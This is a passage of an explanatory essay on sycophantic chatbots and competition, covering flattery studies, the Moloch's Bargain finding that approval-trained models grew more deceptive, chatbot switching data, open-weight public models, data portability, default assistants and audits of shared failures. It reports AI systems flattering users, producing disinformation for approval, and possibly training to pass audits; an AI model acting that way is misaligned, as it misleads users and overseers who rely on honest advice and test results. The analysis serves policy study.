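*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* cites an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value when asked what they expect from AI. People's choices in experiments are less consistent. Participants preferred support to criticism in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, but disliked extra flattery in the one by Conlon and Schwardmann. If the newspaper model applies, competition would push companies towards the amount of flattery users like best, which may be more than is good for them.

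A flattering chatbot also competes with the user's friends. In one study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a flattering or a neutral chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering one felt more strongly that they had discussed the problem enough, and expected that it would take more effort for a friend, relative or partner to understand them. The effects were small, but they would make people less likely to seek a second opinion. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, those assigned the flattering chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

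Training for an audience's approval can have worse effects than flattery. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14 per cent, while votes rose by 4.9 per cent and disinformation by 22.3 per cent. This happened even when the models had instructions to stay truthful. The models wrote advertisements, campaign messages and posts rather than advice, so the figures do not apply to chatbots, but the incentive is similar.

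Users who dislike flattery may do little to discourage it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some people who noticed flattery stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. If these people stop asking for advice, the ratings companies collect on advice will increasingly come from people who don't mind flattery.

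### How many chatbots people use

Competition can correct an adviser's mistakes only if people compare advisers or switch between them. *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), by the mobile-app tracking firm Apptopia, estimates that 86 per cent of American users of chatbot apps regularly used only one in the second quarter of 2026. Another 11 per cent used two, and 3 per cent used three or more. An app counted only if the person opened it at least five times in a month.

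Other measures suggest more overlap. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that in a February 2026 survey, 44 per cent of American adults said they ever used ChatGPT, 24 per cent Gemini and 17 per cent Microsoft's Copilot. The shares for all seven chatbots in the survey add up to 116 per cent, so some people must use more than one. *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*, from the payments trade publication PYMNTS, reports that 66 per cent of respondents used ChatGPT to manage their finances and 54 per cent used Gemini. If both figures describe the same group of respondents, at least 20 per cent used both for the same kind of task.

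The app count probably misses many second opinions, because it excludes websites and because a person needs to ask a second chatbot about a bakery only once. But people who use two chatbots for similar tasks don't necessarily ask both the same question, and none of these sources measures how often they do.

Software developers seem to spread their use across more models. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that apps on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, commonly used several models at once. OpenRouter exists to make this easy, so its customers may be unusual even among developers.

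People who try a rival chatbot do not usually spend less time with their old one. Apptopia compared the time people spent in their usual app in the 30 days before and after they downloaded another. In three of the four cases, they kept using the new app but spent more time in the old one than before. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, who spent 13.5 per cent less time in ChatGPT. Apptopia had no comparison group, and people may download a second chatbot when they are using chatbots more anyway.

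Memory of past conversations could also tie users to one company. If a chatbot remembers the accountant's savings and her quarrel with her boss, she doesn't have to explain them again. The size of this effect is unknown because the figures on switching don't separate it from the effects of habit and satisfaction. But attachment can grow without memory. In the three-week study, participants felt increasingly understood by the chatbot even though the researchers erased its record after every conversation.

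### Public and open-weight models

A government could fund a chatbot that does not depend on subscriptions. In September 2025, for example, two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Such a model's errors will be independent of other chatbots' errors if its developers choose different training text and reward something other than users' approval. If they train it on answers from the leading chatbots, as the developers of OLMo 3 did for much of its preference data, users get another brand but no more diverse advice. Several services can also run the same open-weight model under different names, so a user who asks two of them may be consulting the same model twice.

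The main difficulty is quality. A public model much weaker than its rivals may make different mistakes only because it makes more of them, and few people would consult it. There is also a theoretical objection. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory of competition to many users with different interests. If companies can tailor a chatbot to each user, they compete for each one separately, and a version of the earlier guarantee protects every user. But an open-weight model has to behave the same way towards everyone, so its developer may hold back useful information because some users would act on it in ways the developer dislikes. In the paper's example, all users can end up learning almost nothing.

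In that theory, tailoring helps because each user picks whichever chatbot serves her best. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving models information about the user also makes them more agreeable. An open-weight model without that information may therefore lose the theoretical advantage of tailoring but flatter the user less.

### Moving a user's history

Switching to another company would be easier for the accountant if she could take her history with her. Since 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right to receive, in machine-readable form, the data they have provided to a company and to pass it to another. That right does not clearly cover what a chatbot has inferred about them.

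Making her chat history easier to transfer doesn't make different chatbots' errors more independent, because it affects which company she uses, not how any company trains its model. It could even make her advisers less independent. Her history contains a year of complaints about her job and the first chatbot's encouraging replies, so the second chatbot would start with her leaning and the first chatbot's opinion, like a pathologist who reads a colleague's report before looking at the slide. Companies could reduce this risk by letting her transfer facts, such as her savings, separately from her opinions and the first chatbot's answers.

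### Rules on default assistants

The assistant that comes with a phone has an advantage over its rivals. In a PYMNTS survey of AI platform users, 73 per cent of Android users had used Gemini, compared with 49 per cent of iPhone users. PYMNTS attributes the gap to default placement. *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With*, also from PYMNTS, gives the same explanation for the continued use of Google Assistant, the older product that Google plans to replace. People who choose Android may also like Google's products more, so the default may explain only part of the 24-point gap.

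The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 can apply to virtual assistants, and it provides for screens where users choose a default. Such a screen could spread people across more companies, so that one model's mistake would reach fewer of them. But each person would still have one adviser, and many might pick the best-known option. To give the accountant independent advice, a rule would have to make a second opinion easy to get, for example with a button that sends a neutrally worded version of her question to another company's model.

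### Audits of joint failure

A regulator that tests each chatbot separately can miss the failures that chatbots share, which matter most to someone who asks several. Three chatbots that each give dangerous advice on 5 per cent of questions get the same score whether they fail on the same questions or on different ones.

An audit of joint failure would have users with different leanings ask every company's chatbot the same questions, and count how often all the chatbots gave bad advice. Collina and colleagues leave open the closely related question of how to test whether a market's chatbots together satisfy the paper's condition. The audit could identify the questions on which switching to another brand would not help and a differently trained model would be most useful.

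Rewarding companies for reducing joint failures would also be safer than rewarding them for lowering the correlation between their errors. A company could lower that correlation by making new mistakes on questions its rivals answer correctly, but it can reduce joint failures only by giving good advice where all its rivals fail.

The audit's weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as bad advice. If companies train their chatbots to pass, the chatbots will all learn the auditor's judgements, including any mistaken ones. They would then fail together less often on the test, even as they became more alike. An auditor could limit this by keeping the questions secret, replacing them often and using cases whose outcomes are already known, such as bakeries that opened three years ago.
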